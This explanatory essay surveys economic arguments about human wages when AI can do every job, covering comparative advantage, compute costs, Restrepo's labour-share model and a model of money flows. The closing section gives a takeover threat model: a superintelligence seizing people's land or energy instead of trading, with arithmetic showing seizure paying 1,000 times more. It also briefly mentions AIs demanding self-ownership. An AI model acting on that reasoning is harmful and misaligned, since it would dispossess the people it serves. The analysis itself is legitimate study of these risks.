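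Steven Byrnes (2025) points out in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* that two familiar economic principles give opposite predictions about an AI that could do everything an ambitious person does. One principle is that labour keeps its value as the population grows, because people find new productive things to do. The other is that a manufactured product gets cheaper as demand for it grows, because factories expand and improve. Such an AI would be both a worker and a manufactured product, so its chips and electricity would be expensive according to the first principle and cheap according to the second.

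In Byrnes's account, supply and demand both keep rising, and the price at any moment depends on which is ahead. He left open in that essay which would end up ahead, but he guessed, from the amount of calculation a human brain does, that running a superhuman AI would cost well under 10 cents an hour at today's prices. If so, nobody would pay a person more than 10 cents an hour for work that such an AI could do equally fast. The guess is very uncertain, because nobody has built such an AI.

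Byrnes also thinks the race would make the world economy grow far more than 100% a year. A high price would make it very profitable to build more chips, and a low one would make it very profitable to find new work for them. Most economists consider such growth absurd. In the discussion under *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, Byrnes blamed this partly on their training, which gives them separate intuitions for labour and capital. A reader objected that economists also have the concept of human capital, and that Byrnes's complaint was really about particular economists.

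### When help costs more than it saves

In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, Steve Newman (2024) replied to Noah Smith that people might not be worth hiring even at a very low wage. One reason is that they would do the work worse, and in most jobs a worse worker wastes more of something valuable. Patients would prefer an AI surgeon with a higher success rate, and a company wouldn't trust its van to a human driver if AIs had fewer accidents.

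In the earlier example, when a computing hour costs $2, an hour of a person's work on B saves at most 20 cents of computing. If she spoils 25 cents' worth of materials in that hour that an AI would have used properly, her employer loses money even if she works for free. If a computing hour cost $20, she would save up to $2, and the same waste would matter much less.

Newman's second reason is that an AI might finish a job in less time than it takes to explain it to a person. If instructing the person and checking her work takes six minutes of computing for every hour she works, that uses up all the computing time she saves. The price of computing doesn't affect this, since the saving and the supervision are both measured in computing time.

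One reader of *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* compared an AI trading with people to an adult accepting a toddler's offer to cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients. Few people would risk the ingredients, even though the toddler would work for free.

Newman also doubted that people could retrain fast enough, a problem Noah Smith had already raised. AI might take over medicine for ten years and then leave it because computing power had become more valuable elsewhere, but by then the medical schools would have declined.

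### Wages when AI can do every job

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) examines wages in a model of the whole economy. He wrote the paper for an NBER volume, and has served on an economic advisory council for the AI company Anthropic since May 2025. He assumes that AI becomes able to do every kind of work, including physical work with machines it controls, and that each kind takes a finite amount of computing. He also assumes that total computing grows without limit, that markets are competitive, and that doubling all inputs doubles output.

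He distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, must expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its value rises without limit. Supplementary work, which might include crafts and hospitality, can stay at a fixed level without holding growth back.

In the model, computing eventually does at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose instead that only people grew food while computing made everything else. The amount of food would stay roughly fixed as other goods multiplied, so another meal would become more valuable until it was worth using computing to grow food. Restrepo notes that this doesn't contradict Ricardo. Comparative advantage doesn't require each side to make something the other doesn't. When one of two trading countries is much larger, it may make both goods, and its costs then set the prices.

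Once computing does all the bottleneck work, people who share in that work earn the value of the computing they save. Someone who can do several tasks should choose the one that would take the most computing. In the example with goods A and B, the worker saves a tenth of a computing hour by making B and only a hundredth by making A. Her wage is therefore the value of a tenth of a computing hour, the same ceiling as before. In supplementary work that AI leaves to people, wages are below the value of the computing it would take to replace the workers, because otherwise employers would automate the work.

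If *H* is the amount of computing needed to replace all human workers and *Q* is the amount the economy has, labour's share of income can be at most

*H*/(*Q* + *H*)

Suppose *H* is 100, each unit of computing produces one unit of output, and AI can do every job:

| Computing | Total output | Total wages | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

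Wages stay the same while nearly all the new income goes to the owners of computing power. Restrepo cites an estimate that the economy might eventually do 10<sup>54</sup> calculations a second, compared with at most about 10<sup>18</sup> for a human brain. Labour's share of income would then be too small to measure.

But he also finds that workers' total wages would be at least as high as before AI. A small group of workers could always leave and produce things the old way, so in a competitive market employers must pay them at least what they could make by doing that.

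This result applies to the total, so particular workers could still lose. Restrepo expects wages to change gradually if a shortage of computing power limits automation. If a lack of methods limits it instead, people who do the last unautomated tasks may earn very high wages until someone finds a way to automate those tasks, and then their wages may fall suddenly.

### Competing for land and energy

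People who left to produce things the old way would need land and energy, and Restrepo acknowledges that his argument about wages fails if they have to compete with AI for these resources. Someone who earns 20 cents an hour for 2,500 hours a year could buy 25,000 units of good A with her $500. But if a solar company offers her landlord $1,000 a year for the acre that grows her food, she will lose the land.

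Noah Smith made a similar point about horses. They had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but once people had motor vehicles, the city land used for stables and the time spent looking after horses were worth more in other uses. A reader of *AGI will not make labor worthless* concluded that people might keep a comparative advantage "only in theory" if the resources that kept them alive could produce more AI labour instead. Another reader replied that this would require AI to be a perfect substitute for people, which is a very big assumption.

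Restrepo thinks AI would also help to supply more energy and usable land. Even if it didn't, he shows that the combined total of wages and income from land would still rise. But higher rents don't help a worker who owns no land. *AGI Scenarios*, a formal study by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, warns that a shortage of resources nobody can reproduce may lower wages further.

Noah Smith thought a shortage of chips might protect people. He cited Rock's Law, a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, as a sign that energy isn't the only thing limiting computing. In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, a March 2024 email exchange, Newman asked why someone who cared only about output wouldn't use the resources that support people to build more chip factories. Noah Smith answered that this depended on the technology, and that governments could prevent it with a simple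 limit on the energy that data centres use.

They eventually agreed that people would have plenty of work if nature or the law limited the amount of AI. Without such a limit, many people could become desperately poor unless they had a share of the wealth. Newman didn't expect a serious natural limit. When Noah Smith republished his essay in 2026, he stressed that his argument required constraints on AI that don't apply to people, and said it could be read as a case for restricting data centres. So his conclusion now depends largely on what governments do.

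### Work that customers want from a person

The wage ceiling applies only if customers would accept an AI's work instead. One of Byrnes's readers pointed out that people still play in chess tournaments although computers are unbeatable, and that the law requires human jurors and notaries. Rich people might also pay for human company or handmade goods as a sign of status.

Restrepo thinks hospitality and live performance may remain human work, but he doubts that people would always insist on a human therapist, because an AI could imitate the best therapists, know the patient perfectly and be available at any hour. He models the human touch as the extra computing an AI needs to make up for lacking it. That assumption would fail if some customers refused an AI however good it was, since no amount of computing would then be enough. In that case, a singer's wages would depend on how much her audience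 could pay.

Byrnes replied that such jobs don't bring people any new resources. If people sold their services only to one another but bought food and electricity from AIs, their money would gradually leave the group. Some of them would need other income, such as from property or a government payment. But people with that income would be fine with or without jobs.

### An economy that leaves people out

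Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, reach a stronger conclusion with a mathematical model of money passing between buyers and sellers. One case has two powerful AIs and two less capable people, and every buyer gets more benefit per dollar from either AI than from either person. In equilibrium, there is no trade between the AIs and the people.

The AIs don't buy from people because they get more for their money by buying from each other or making things themselves. A person who kept buying from AIs would eventually run out of money, since none of it would come back to her. She therefore does better to trade only with the other person or make things for herself.

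The two-agent version shows why even a better product may not be worth buying. Suppose Ann spends a share *p* of her money on Ben's products in each period, and Ben spends a share *q* of his on hers. In the long run, Ann holds *q*/(*p* + *q*) of all the money. If she gets a benefit of *a* per dollar from her own products and *b* from Ben's, her benefit in each period is

*q*(*pb* + (1 − *p*)*a*)/(*p* + *q*)

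Let *a* be 1, *b* be 1.5 and *q* be 1. If Ann buys only from herself, she ends up with all the money and a benefit of 1. If she buys only from Ben, she gets 50% more per dollar but holds only half the money, so her benefit is 0.75. Cai and colleagues show that the two trade in equilibrium only if each gets at least twice as much per dollar from the other's products as from their own.

These results depend on very restrictive assumptions. The model fixes the benefit per dollar, so sellers can't attract customers by cutting prices. In the example with goods A and B, a person could sell B for 10 cents. An AI's owner would then get twice as much B per dollar from her as from computing, which contradicts the assumption that AIs are always the better suppliers. The model also doesn't distinguish between goods, so it leaves out the differences in relative cost that create comparative advantage.

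The model also assumes that people who run out of money get no benefit even from what they make for themselves, although in reality Ann could still cook her own dinner with no money. Everyone spends the same shares of their money forever, and the money supply is fixed. Only benefits in the distant future count, so the model would count no benefit to a person who spent her savings on a cure for an illness. Cai and colleagues plan to add different goods, near-term benefits and a changing money supply.

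The model does illustrate Byrnes's point about money leaving the group. People can't buy from AIs indefinitely if nobody outside the group will pay for their work or property.

### Living from property

In the last row of the table for Restrepo's model, the owners of computing receive 9,900 units of income and workers receive 100. If people in general received a tenth of the owners' income, they would get nearly ten times as much from it as from all their wages. Restrepo suggests paying everyone an income from these gains, or treating computing as a public resource and sharing out its returns.

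Noah Smith suggested to Newman that, instead of taking collective ownership of AI, a government could nationalise natural resources and pay the proceeds to everyone through a fund like Alaska's. He thought this would be easier and would have the same effect in the long run. He had assumed in his essay that people own AI and receive its profits, but worried that AIs might one day successfully demand to own themselves.

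### Taking instead of trading

People who live off their property depend on others respecting it. Yudkowsky argued in 2024 that Ricardo's law would not protect people from a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. The law didn't protect horses when cars arrived. It also didn't mean that Europeans would gain more by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land, because the land could be worth more to Europeans than its inhabitants' labour. Similarly, he thought a superintelligence would get more out of the sunlight that reaches Earth than people could produce with it.

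*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* traces the problem to Ricardo's assumption that each country can refuse to trade, which horses could not do. A dictator of England who conquered Portugal might still divide the work by comparative advantage, forcing everyone in Portugal to make wine. The Portuguese would specialise, but they wouldn't be trading, and he could keep all the gains.

The essay *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* compares what an AI gains by trading with a person to what it could gain by taking her energy. A person uses 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI uses 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, she saves 10,000 joules and the AI saves 10. But if the AI took the 10,000 joules she spends on one video, it could make 500 videos.

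Taking the energy is therefore worth 1,000 times as much to the AI as the trade. If the AI would lose only the trade by failing, trying would be worthwhile at any chance of success above one in 1,000. A punishment for failure would raise that threshold, and an AI that cared about people might not try at all.

The essay also gives reasons why strong countries don't usually invade weaker ones. They rarely have such a large lead in everything, wars damage the winner too, and voters may object. In addition, most of a country's value is in its people and infrastructure, which take time and effort to rebuild or control. An AI that could easily replace both would have less reason not to invade.
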